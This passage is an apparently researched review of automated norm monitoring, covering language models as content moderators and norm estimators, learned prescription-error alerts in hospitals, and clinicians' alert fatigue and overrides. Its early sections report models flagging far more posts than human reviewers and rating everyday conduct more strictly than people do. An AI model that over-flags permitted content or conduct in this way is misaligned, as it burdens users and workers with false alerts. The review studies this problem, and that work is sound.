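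Spelling out the exceptions to a rule seems to make models less harsh. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,000 posts they had labelled from the social network Bluesky. Given only short definitions of what to flag, such as nudity or threats, the models flagged far more posts than the human reviewers did. Adding detailed rules on scope and exceptions roughly halved the number of posts they flagged. Even with the full policy, the models tended to flag too many posts. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the reviewers judged 27 unsafe, while GPT-5.6 flagged about 50 (inferred from its precision of 31% and recall of 58%). Gemini 3.5 did better, with a precision of 55% and a recall of 67%.

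Language models can also take a rule's purpose into account. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, compared 115 people with several models on rules such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, meant to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A well-behaved guide dog breaks the wording but not the purpose, while a squawking parrot does the opposite. Software that applied the ban by detecting dogs would flag the guide dog and miss the parrot. Both wording and purpose influenced the models' verdicts, as they did people's, even in cases that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended.

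It is less clear that model judges are generally stricter than people. In *The Culture Within* (2026), three people and two models judged whether a chatbot's advice fitted a country's documented norm. One model disagreed with the people on 15 of 105 judgments and was stricter in 13 of them. The other model's results were nearly the same, but the sample is small. In *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test based on professional codes of ethics, people found a violation in items designed to be harmless 13.6% of the time and the model 12.3%, which is not a significant difference. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that some models consistently flag too much and others too little. A buyer would therefore have to test the particular model, preferably against people's judgments of whether a norm was violated rather than their judgments of the facts.

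### Disagreement among labellers

Most training methods need a single answer for each item, so someone has to resolve disagreements between labellers. In *TenetBench*, an adjudicator settled the disputes, which produced the 13.6% figure. When the researchers used the majority vote of the three annotators instead, the figure rose to 18.9%. This increase is about four times the difference between the people and the model.

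Many large datasets hide the problem by collecting only one or a few labels per item. If 12 out of 20 people would call an outfit a violation, a single labeller's answer is largely a matter of luck, and the label doesn't show a system trained on it that people were closely divided. Balagopalan and colleagues instead trained their models on all 20 answers separately, which gave them more data and let them avoid choosing in advance what share of labellers makes a violation.

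Experienced people disagree in real work too. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million decisions by moderators of 24 mostly political or controversial Reddit communities. About one in seven decisions was part of a case in which moderators took opposite actions. These disputes were relatively common over trolling, where the verdict depends on the writer's intent. Moderators who reversed another human moderator's decision had, on average, 51 more days of experience than the person they reversed.

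Nearly half of the disputed decisions came from cases involving a bot. Reddit's bots mostly apply written rules, such as removing any comment that contains a listed word, so they work like the fact-then-rule method. When a bot acted first in a dispute, it had removed the comment 95% of the time, compared with 31% when a person acted first. This fits the idea that such systems are harsher than people, but it doesn't show how often bots are wrong, because the count excludes removals that nobody challenged. Alipour and colleagues also found that language models matched the moderators' final decision less well in disputed cases than in undisputed ones.

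A language model asked the same question many times doesn't reproduce the range of people's opinions. Nunes and colleagues adjusted each model's randomness to match people's spread of answers as closely as possible, but the models' answers still varied only about half to three-fifths as much as people's. According to *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026), better prompts reduce the problem. A developer who replaces 20 human labellers with 20 runs of one model will probably still overestimate how much people agree.

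### Detecting breaches of social norms in text

Some systems try to detect breaches of unwritten social norms. An early example from 2023 had funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which wanted software to help people from different cultures understand each other. Its two developers started with thousands of short accounts of personal experiences, each labelled with an emotion. They treated accounts of guilt, shame or embarrassment as norm violations, and accounts of pride or gratitude as compliance. They had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, identify the norm broken in each violation, and sorted a sample of its answers into ten broad norms, such as politeness and trust. A second language model then scored every account on those ten norms and on ten social emotions.

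An automatic search for simple formulas that separated the two groups reached 94% accuracy. The formulas used emotions and whether the account sounded good or bad, but none used the scores for the norms. On two other collections of text, in which half the actions were violations, the formulas averaged 68% and 76% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The system had mainly learned how people feel after breaking a norm, which is an unreliable sign of a violation, since people may be proud of cheating or embarrassed by something harmless like tripping on stage.

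Newer models can estimate the norm directly. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate 555 combinations of behaviour and setting were, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. The comparison favoured the model, because it was predicting the average while the participants gave their own opinions. But in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, 320 people also estimated the average, and the models still did clearly better than the typical person.

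The models' remaining mistakes are similar. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7 out of 9, while people rated it 6.4, probably because people were thinking of hymns and scripture. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same mistake. Adding a second model as a check therefore helps little. People's errors are more varied and tend to cancel out when averaged, and combining people's estimates with the models' gave the best results.

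This accuracy doesn't extend to differences between cultures. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. They also ranked societies poorly by acceptance of a given behaviour, with an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33 with the survey. They did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary conduct such as talking or reading a newspaper, which is closer to what an AI would monitor in a workplace. Asking in the local language helped only modestly. When the researchers named no society, the answers were closest to the models' estimates for the United States in three cases out of four.

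Moral values show a similar pattern. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates for 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped the others, especially those in the Middle East. Newer models have improved on older or smaller ones, whose estimates in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) often correlated negatively or not at all with people's attitudes. Because people within a country also disagree, specifying the country isn't enough to determine the correct label. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) found no single national answer that could serve as one.

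All four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested also rated conduct as less acceptable than the respondents did, by an average of about 0.4 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. About 70% of the respondents were students, so an older sample might have been stricter. The models may also have learned stricter norms from old text, since *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports that people now accept more than they used to. If a model both understates differences between countries and rates conduct too strictly, it can cause false alerts. Suppose people in one country rate eating at one's desk at +0.6, people in another rate it at −0.6, and a monitor flags anything below zero. Halving the difference moves the first country's rating to +0.3, and the extra strictness lowers it to −0.1. The monitor then flags employees there for something their colleagues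 find acceptable.

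## Expert reviews of alerts learned from past medical practice

Hospital records show what doctors did but rarely whether it was right, so researchers who train software on them need another way to grade its alerts. They usually ask doctors or pharmacists to read a sample and decide which alerts were worth sending. The software can run on old records, so its mistakes don't affect anyone on a ward. The reviews give an estimate of precision that depends on the reviewers' opinion of what counts as a real problem.

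### The Pittsburgh reviews

The main hypothesis of the University of Pittsburgh project is that unusual clinical decisions are errors often enough to justify the alerts, according to its web page, *Outlier-based clinical monitoring and alerting*. The US National Institutes of Health funded the work from 2007 on, and the page lists no company among the funders.

The heart-surgery study used records from 4,486 patients. Hauskrecht and colleagues trained their models on patients from 2002 to 2004 and applied them to 1,608 patients from the next two years. The software looked for missing laboratory tests, missing drugs, and drugs that doctors had continued when they would normally have stopped them. It produced 4,870 candidate alerts, and the researchers picked 222 for review. Fifteen physicians who knew this kind of care, 12 of them still in specialist training, worked in groups of three. Each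 physician read 44 or 45 alerts alongside the patients' records and judged whether each alert was useful and whether they would act on it. An alert counted as useful if at least two of the three reviewers said so.

By that standard, 121 of the alerts (55%) were useful, and 114 warranted action. The useful share rose from 25% among the lowest-scoring alerts to 66% among the highest-scoring ones. The score gave some information about errors, but not much. A randomly chosen useful alert would have a higher score than a randomly chosen useless one 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

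In one useful alert, the software recommended a potassium supplement for a patient in shock from a failing heart who was taking the diuretic furosemide and had low potassium. In a mistaken alert, it recommended stopping warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, in a patient with a new heart valve. The patient's clotting test result was high, but people with a mechanical valve need an even higher one. Hauskrecht and colleagues attribute some of the false alerts to treatments given in a planned order, such as the switch from heparin to warfarin after valve surgery, because the software couldn't track that order.

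The 55% precision comes from a sample that doesn't represent what a ward would have experienced. The researchers deliberately picked more of the high-scoring alerts, and they favoured patients with several alerts so that a reviewer could judge them all from one record. Precision would probably have been lower if all 4,870 candidate alerts had been sent out.

The reviewers also often disagreed about whether an alert was useful. Any two members of a group gave the same answer for between 59% and 80% of their alerts, while two people tossing coins would agree on about half. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.18 to 0.60, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A different trio would have reached a different verdict on many of these alerts, so the 55% reflects these reviewers' opinions more than the number of actual errors.

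Hauskrecht and colleagues then turned to intensive care, using the records of 24,658 patient stays. They kept only the models that predicted well, 255 out of nearly 1,300, and had 16 physicians grade 400 alerts from a selection of those models. The physicians judged 52% of the alerts to be true, with 66% for missing tests and 44% for missing drugs. The researchers estimated that a live system would send between 0.55 and 0.95 alerts per patient per day. In a unit with 20 patients, that is 11 to 19 alerts a day, about half of them wrong.

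The fuller intensive-care study came out in 2016. The researchers trained the models on 16,500 cases, ran them on the other 8,158, and asked 18 intensive-care clinicians to assess 240 of the alerts. The share judged valid ranged from 44% to 71% overall, from 31% to 61% for drug orders, and from 44% to 75% for laboratory orders. This study had more than five times as many patients as the earlier one, but its alerts were not dramatically better, although the two can't be compared closely because they sampled alerts differently.

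### MedAware in Boston and Israel

The Israeli company MedAware sells a detector of this kind. In *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, Nagata, Tsuji and colleagues (2021) write that, as far as they know, the detector is the first commercial system to use machine learning against prescription errors. They say the report on its use in a live ward doesn't explain how the software learns, probably for commercial reasons. An outsider can therefore see which prescriptions it flags but not exactly what norm it has learned.

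Researchers in Boston ran MedAware on outpatient records from two academic medical centres from 2009 to 2013. It generated 10,668 alerts, and reviewers checked 300 of them against the patients' charts. According to MedCity News (2019), 92% were accurate given the data available and 79.7% were clinically valuable, so roughly one alert in eight was accurate but not clinically valuable. About two-thirds of MedAware's alerts would not have come from the hospitals' existing software, which is good evidence that a learned norm can catch problems nobody had written a rule for.

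The study also estimated that the alerts would have saved one of the hospitals, Brigham and Women's, $1.3 million. No doctor had received any of the alerts, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how often doctors would have heeded them and how many patients would otherwise have come to harm. MedAware's chief executive told MedCity News that the estimate proved the product's benefit to a hospital's bottom line, but these assumptions make it weaker than proof.

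In the Israeli study, Segal and colleagues tested MedAware in live use at Sheba Medical Center, where it checked 78,017 prescriptions and flagged about 0.4% of them. Segal and colleagues reported that 43% of the alerts led to changes in later orders. Nagata and colleagues give counts of 282 alerts and 135 changed prescriptions, which would make 48%. The original 43% is preferable, but by either figure most alerts led to no change in later orders.

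A changed order is a different kind of evidence from a reviewer's verdict, because the doctor on the ward knows things that aren't in the record and changing an order takes more commitment than ticking "useful" on a form. But doctors often change orders as patients get better or worse, so without a comparison group nobody can tell how many of these changes would have happened anyway.

*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (Bonesteel, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) compares MedAware with Sheba's older rule-based software. MedAware sent close to 100 times fewer alerts, which were five times more clinically relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. The last two figures only make sense as rates per alert. If the old software sent 10,000 alerts and doctors changed an order after 5% of them, it would prompt 500 changes. MedAware would send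 100 alerts, and doctors would change an order after 43. MedAware would waste far less time, but the old software would still prompt about 12 times as many changes. Whether a hospital should switch depends on how many of those 500 changes protected a patient, which the comparison does not show.

These results come largely from people with a stake in them. Two of the article's authors, Eyal Zimlichman of Sheba and David Bates of Brigham and Women's, also took part in MedAware studies, and the article presents case studies from a network of health leaders that Sheba founded. The numbers may still be right, but it would be useful for a hospital with no connection to the product to repeat the chart review.

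### MedGuard in Taiwan

MedGuard, made by the Taiwanese company AESOP Technology, checks whether the drugs on a prescription fit the diagnoses in the patient's chart. Its learned norm is a table of which drugs go with which diagnoses and with which other drugs. The developers derived it from 1.3 billion prescriptions in Taiwan's national health insurance database, which covers 23 million people. For example, azathioprine, an immunosuppressant, rarely accompanies a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes or insomnia. If those are the only diagnoses in the chart, MedGuard flags the drug and suggests diagnoses that would explain it.

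Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, followed 44 physicians who used MedGuard at one hospital in 2023. The software flagged 2.28% of 438,558 prescriptions, and the physicians accepted its advice on 56.55% of those. The prescribing physicians, rather than a panel, judged the alerts.

That acceptance rate measures something different from the Pittsburgh results, though the figures look similar. Physicians accepted an alert by importing a suggested diagnosis into the chart or entering a correction by hand. The most commonly accepted diagnosis was ordinary high blood pressure. If a doctor prescribes amlodipine for blood pressure but forgets to record the condition, the doctor gets an alert and clicks on the suggestion, and the patient keeps taking the same pill. The better record may help the next doctor, but the prescription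 was already fine. Liu and colleagues report that some acceptances did lead to adjusted prescriptions, but the headline rate combines these with acceptances that only corrected the record. It would also include any case in which a hurried doctor picked a diagnosis simply because it justified the drug.

Acceptance fell from 72% to 51% over the year and then levelled off. Alert fatigue could explain the fall, but so could a change in who used the software, since only 17 physicians took part at the start and whole departments joined later. The rate also varied between specialties, from 97% in ophthalmology to 25% in psychiatry, 11% in blood diseases and cancer, and 0% in rheumatology. Cancer doctors may ignore good advice, or they may often have sound reasons for combinations that are rare nationally. A panel of independent cancer specialists could have helped to separate these explanations.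 The study had no comparison group, and at least one author was affiliated with AESOP.

### The errors that trigger no alert

To measure recall, experts have to read orders that the software did not flag, and nearly all of them are fine. If one unflagged order in 200 is wrong, they have to read about 2,000 to find ten errors.

Few researchers have had experts review these alerts. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies published between 2015 and April 2025. Among systems that learn from past records without labels, as MedAware does, precision often exceeded 75%. However, the review cites only four studies for this, two of them on MedAware, and found that recall was not systematically evaluated. Twelve of the 22 studies used data from a single hospital, and tests at an outside hospital or on new patients were rare. Only one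 study used a large language model, so the review offers almost no evidence about how today's models would perform.

One shortcut is to test the software on errors that people have already caught. Nagata and colleagues did this at Kyushu University Hospital in Japan with their own detector, which learned the usual range of doses for a patient's age and weight. The detector flagged 27 of 31 wrong doses (87%) that the hospital's pharmacists had corrected in 2019. One was a dose of furosemide for a 460-gram baby at more than 14 times the maximum. But errors that pharmacists catch are probably easier to notice, so recall could be much lower for errors that nobody catches.

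The same researchers also created artificial errors by doubling the maximum dose, and the detector had a precision of 98.6% in a test with these errors. Its precision would be much lower in practice, because half the prescriptions in the test were errors, whereas the real error rate for these drugs was between 0.01% and 0.44%. Recalculating the detector's precision with those rates gives a range from under 1% to about 24%.

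Some systems learn from pharmacists' past decisions instead of from doctors' orders. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a systematic review, describes a system combining machine learning with written rules that caught 74% of the orders needing a pharmacist's intervention, with a precision of 74%. Jercich identifies the system's developer as the company Lumio Medical in *Machine learning-based CDS can accurately intercept Rx errors, study finds*.

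In the most thorough recent test, *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026), Jeong, Heo and colleagues in Korea built software to check prescriptions for anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. The software has 44 written rules about the patient and 1,129 about drug combinations. It also has a machine-learning model, trained on 75,200 prescriptions from one hospital, that estimates the chance that a pharmacist would intervene. If a prescription breaks a written rule, the software ignores that estimate and treats the risk as 100%.

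At least two pharmacists reviewed every anticoagulant prescription in the test periods, whether or not the software had flagged it. The table gives the results for the home hospital (A) and for the main test at each of two other hospitals, where the researchers had not retrained or adjusted the software.

| Hospital | Prescriptions | Alerts | Alerts judged relevant | Alerts needing intervention |
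|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 466 | 88 | 78 (89%) | 12 (14%) |
| B | 966 | 310 | 243 (78%) | 82 (26%) |
| C | 417 | 117 | 107 (91%) | 22 (19%) |

The software caught all 120 errors that the pharmacists found, including those in a small second test at hospital C. This is impressive, but the software flagged between a fifth and a third of all prescriptions, so it would be expected to catch most errors. MedAware flagged one prescription in 250. Jeong and colleagues urge caution because the test periods lasted only days. The paper lists a company, ZerOne AI, among its authors' affiliations.

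The last two columns also cast doubt on any precision figure reported without a definition of a correct alert. An alert was "relevant" if it was reasonable for a pharmacist to take a look. At hospital A, precision was 89% by that standard, but 14% if only prescriptions that needed intervention counted. Some of the high figures in the literature may be due as much to a lenient definition as to a good detector.

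### When the reviewers share the habit

An alert that reviewers agree is sensible may still not help any patient. Hêche and colleagues mention one live deployment that reported lower costs and shorter hospital stays, but most of the studies don't measure what happens to patients after an alert. To find out whether alerts help, researchers have to compare patients treated with and without them, preferably assigned at random.

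A more awkward problem is that the reviewers may have learned the same norm as the software. The Pittsburgh reviewers were specialists in critical care or surgery, and the records came from a teaching hospital in the Pittsburgh area. In all of the group's reviews, reviewers rated alerts about missing tests more favorably than alerts about missing drugs. This may be because doctors forget tests more often, but a doctor trained where every patient gets a daily blood count will also think a missing count deserves an alert, even if the result would not change the patient's care. If the hospital orders too many tests, the software learns to flag missing ones and the reviewers endorse its alerts.

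Reviewers from another hospital would help with a local habit but not a regional one. Jeong and colleagues cite evidence that doctors depart from the approved use of newer anticoagulants for an irregular heartbeat in 32% of cases in Asia, compared with 14% in North America. This is probably because doctors in Asia worry more about bleeding. Yet studies link unapproved low doses to more strokes and other clots, without a matching fall in major bleeding. Software that learned only from records of such prescribing would rate a low dose as fairly normal, and reviewers with the same worry might agree. The Korean system's written dosing rules come from the approved drug labels, so they can flag a low dose however common it has become.

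In *Associations of physicians’ prescribing experience, work hours, and workload with prescription errors*, Leviatan, Oberman and colleagues (2020) studied whether busy, tired or inexperienced doctors at Sheba make more mistakes. They counted a prescription as a presumed error when a machine-learning system flagged it, without having experts review the flags. Co-author Gideon Stein is apparently the Gidi Stein who co-founded MedAware. False flags would do little harm to such a study if they fell evenly on all doctors. But if senior doctors get the most unusual cases, they will write more unusual prescriptions for good reasons, and the study will overstate their error rate.

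## Hospital records of ignored alerts

Doctors may close an alert without reading it, even when a panel of experts thinks it was worth sending. Hospital software logs each alert and what the doctor did next, so researchers can study millions of these responses.

Most of the logs come from alerts that apply written rules, such as a list of drugs that doctors shouldn't combine. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 studies of software that advises hospital staff. The software followed rules or guidelines in 45 of them and had learned from data in 13. Doctors probably react to an alert in much the same way whichever method produced it. But alerts from learned norms may be rarer or more relevant, so override rates for written rules may not apply to them.

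### Overload and desensitisation

Researchers have proposed two causes of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people receive so many alerts at once that they lack the time or attention to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the more often they see it, even if they receive few others. A hospital with an overload problem should send fewer alerts, whereas one with a desensitisation problem might do better to retire old alerts or change how they look.

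Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary-care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for example that a patient was due for a flu vaccine, and about 326,000 drug alerts, which warned of allergies or drug interactions. Written rules produced both kinds. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

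The results for reminders fit the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. A repeat was a reminder the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. These drops are relative, so a 30% drop takes an acceptance rate of 20% down to 14%. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. Drug alerts showed a similar pattern for repeats, but clinicians accepted so few drug alerts that the result was uncertain.

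If the extra reminders caused the drop, some of them reduced the total number that clinicians accepted. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the rate falls to 14%, and the clinician accepts only 0.56 per visit. Clinicians in the study received a median of 3.2 reminders per visit, so many of them may have been past the point where adding one helped.

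However, the study compared clinicians with each other and didn't vary the number of reminders. Clinicians who get more reminders tend to have sicker patients, who may have more pressing needs than a routine test. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of illnesses, but the clinicians or their patients probably differed in other ways too. Clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders, but if overload were the cause, they should have accepted fewer.

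The researchers found little sign of desensitisation. They followed six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because patients who came later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians were already getting thousands of alerts a year, so they may have stopped paying attention to pop-ups in general before the new ones arrived.

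A study from Singapore provides better evidence for desensitisation. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied a new alert that asked doctors whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter, since leaving one in too long can cause an infection. Over 20 months, 1,152 doctors received the alert 66,049 times and dismissed it 91% of the time. They took an average of 5.9 seconds to deal with their first alert and 2.4 seconds by their 60th. The pattern was similar for interns and senior specialists.

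To measure habit, the researchers gave each doctor a score that started at zero and changed after every alert:

new habit = old habit + α × (action − old habit)

The action is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast habits form. With α at 0.1, the score rises from 0 to 0.1 after one dismissal, 0.19 after two, and 0.65 after ten in a row. One proper response then lowers it only to 0.59. A doctor whose score was one standard deviation higher had 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert, depending on α.

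This doesn't prove that habit was the cause. The score is a running average of past dismissals, so it also rises when a doctor has a lasting reason to dismiss the alert, such as a patient who obviously needs the catheter. The alert came back every time a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone gave a reason for keeping the catheter or ordered its removal. People also get faster at recognising a message they have seen 60 times.

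Desensitisation isn't inevitable, at least when alerts are specific and fairly rare. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors accepted 63% of the 2,361 alerts between 2020 and 2024, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66%.

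Interviews help to explain why doctors ignore alerts, which the logs don't show. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. Some failed to notice alerts. Others recognised an alert by its title or layout and closed it, often without finding this tiring. Working out what a long or ambiguous alert meant did tire them, and some eventually dismissed such alerts on sight. New doctors also learned to dismiss alerts by watching colleagues click through them. Irrelevant alerts, which also annoy drivers with cameras in their cabs, made some of the doctors suspicious of all alerts.

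Several of these doctors said fatigue set in when they were busy. Ancker and colleagues found that workload made no difference in New York, but they measured workload by visits per year, which reveals little about how rushed a clinician was when a particular alert appeared.

### When an override is correct

Ancker and colleagues cite a range of 49% to 96% for override rates, taken from an earlier review. Some recent figures are higher. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined all 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers at a large Alabama hospital received in 2023 and found that prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

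Most of those overrides were probably reasonable. Only 9.7% of the alerts involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest involved a related drug. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it since the allergy was recorded. Many of the recorded reactions, such as nausea, aren't allergic.

But the same records suggest that prescribers had mostly stopped telling the alerts apart. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of that. They overrode 98.5% of alerts for life-threatening reactions and 98.9% for other reactions. If prescribers had been weighing each alert, we would expect larger gaps.

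An override can also be right because the doctor knows something that isn't in the record or plans to deal with the problem later. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode 60% of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The reasons they gave most often were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some no doubt clicked whichever reason was easiest to select, as doctors in Alabama admitted doing, but repeating a blood pressure reading is sensible.

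To find out how many overrides are mistakes, someone has to read the patients' records. The reviewers in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* did so and judged only 7.3% of the alerts clinically appropriate. The base-rate calculation predicts such low precision when real errors are rare. Doctors responded inappropriately to just 6% of all alerts, but nearly two-thirds of those responses were to appropriate alerts. This implies that doctors mishandled roughly half of the appropriate alerts.

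Alerts can have an effect even when a high proportion are overridden. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them. Improvements were less common in the better-designed studies, appearing in 8 of 13 randomised trials compared with 50 of 56 other studies. Most of the studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria.

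Only 11 of the studies measured what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. One found a rise in surgical infections after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses, though the hospital's researchers considered the infection rate acceptable. The alerts probably do some good overall, but the evidence that they help patients is much weaker than the evidence that they change prescriptions.

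### Fewer alerts, tiers and repeats

The simplest remedy is to find the worst alerts and fix or remove them. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) looked at about 1,500 different pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those about allergies and drug interactions. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides in hospital care during the first half of 2023.

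The worst alert was a prompt for doctors to check what medicines a patient had been taking at home. It appeared about 303,000 times in six months, and users took no action 99% of the time. Pharmacists and doctors share this task, and the alert appeared whenever a doctor started before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert, about isolating infectious patients, became much more frequent in April 2023 although nobody had changed its code. The hospital had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, so the rule no longer matched what staff did. A norm learned from data from the masking period could fail in the same way.

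Some bad alerts are hard to remove. Four of the eight that were consistently among the worst existed to meet regulatory requirements. The Mayo work is mainly a method for finding bad alerts, not a test of whether people heed the others once the bad ones are gone. Ancker and colleagues cite limited evidence that they do. After one hospital retired irrelevant alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%.

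A randomised trial tested a more thorough version of this remedy. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes how intensive-care units switched on only the drug-interaction alerts relevant to intensive care. The number of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12%. Bell and colleagues add that patients spent less time in intensive care. This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, and in this trial people selected written rules without using machine learning.

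Hospitals can also sort alerts by severity, so that only the most serious ones interrupt the doctor, or colour-code them, like the traffic-light alerts in some Kenyan clinics. The intensive-care trial is partial evidence for sorting by severity. According to Graafsma and colleagues, it reclassified alerts this way but also switched some off, so the effect of sorting alone can't be separated out. One of the Australian doctors doubted that colour would help for long, because people stop noticing a message that appears 20 times a day, whatever its colour.

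Making the top tier of alerts harder to dismiss can delay urgent treatment. Bell and colleagues describe a trial of an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with a certain antibiotic. The alert delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

Ancker and colleagues suggest removing repeats, which made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts. They didn't test this. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they still accepted about 12% of the repeats, which a hospital would lose if it removed them all. Masud and colleagues propose a narrower rule that drops an allergy alert if the patient has already had the drug without trouble. They estimate that this could remove 52% to 70% of the alerts. Nobody has yet shown that it is safe, and a record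 that a patient received a drug doesn't establish that the patient tolerated it.

Removing repeat alerts can go badly wrong when they come from a learned model that keeps updating its prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) examines software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many hospitals mute an alert for a while after it first appears. In a simulation of this practice, the software ranked a patient who would develop sepsis above one who wouldn't only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Patients who developed sepsis had often triggered a false alert earlier, and the muting then blocked the alert they needed. This software predicts illness rather than assessing anyone's conduct, but a prescribing monitor that rescores patients as their condition changes could have the same problem.

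### Filters trained on past overrides

Another remedy adds a learned filter on top of the written rules. The rules still generate the alerts, but the filter predicts which ones people will ignore and hides them. The filter learns a descriptive norm about how doctors respond to warnings.

Graafsma and colleagues describe a filter of this kind that researchers built from 3.48 million medication alerts at a US university medical centre. To build such a filter, developers label each alert in the log by whether the user heeded or overrode it, and add facts such as the drug, the patient and the prescriber. They then train a model to estimate the chance that a user will heed an alert with those features. The US researchers used 60% of the alerts for training, 20% for adjusting the model and 20% for testing.

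Next, the developers choose a threshold. The US researchers wanted to keep at least 99% of the alerts that users had heeded. For their best model, this meant hiding any alert with less than a 6% chance of being heeded. In use, the filter would score every new alert before it reached the screen and hide those below the threshold.

The filter would have hidden 54% of the alerts, and users had heeded 19% of the rest. Out of every 1,000 alerts, it would have hidden 540, including only about one of the roughly 88 that users heeded.

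The 99% is recall for alerts that users heeded, not for alerts that pointed to a real problem, so it is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose a warning about a certain drug combination appears 100 times on each of two wards and points to a real danger eight times on each. Doctors on a calm ward heed all eight, but tired doctors on an overloaded ward heed only two. A filter trained on the calm ward estimates an 8% chance that a doctor will heed the warning, so it shows the warning. A filter trained on the overloaded ward estimates 2% and hides it, even though the warning is equally accurate on both wards.

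The six mistaken overrides don't count against the second filter in testing, because the log labels those alerts as unwanted. A filter trained on the Alabama responses would have a similar problem. Prescribers there overrode alerts about mild and life-threatening reactions at almost the same rate, so the filter would learn to make little distinction between the two.

The mistake is also hard to undo. Once the filter hides a warning, doctors can't respond to it, so the log no longer gains evidence that could correct the filter. If the filter takes the prescriber into account, it will hide the most alerts from doctors who dismiss nearly all of them, some of whom may most need the warnings.

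Nobody seems to have tested such a filter properly on a ward. Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies, up to May 2023, that used AI to improve hospital medication alerts. None had tested its model at an outside hospital. Two tried to predict users' responses, and neither had put its model into practice. The second of these two, *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (2020), came from Taiwan, and its best model predicted doctors' responses correctly 89% of the time. That figure measures how well the model imitates doctors. The study cites evidence that more than half of overrides happen because the alert was irrelevant, but many others may happen for worse reasons, and the labels don't distinguish between these kinds of override.

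Developers could reduce the danger by still showing a small random share of the low-scoring alerts, so that they keep collecting some evidence about them. They could also have experts judge a sample of overrides and train the filter on those judgments. Expert review would be slower and more expensive, and the experts would sometimes disagree, as the Pittsburgh reviewers did.

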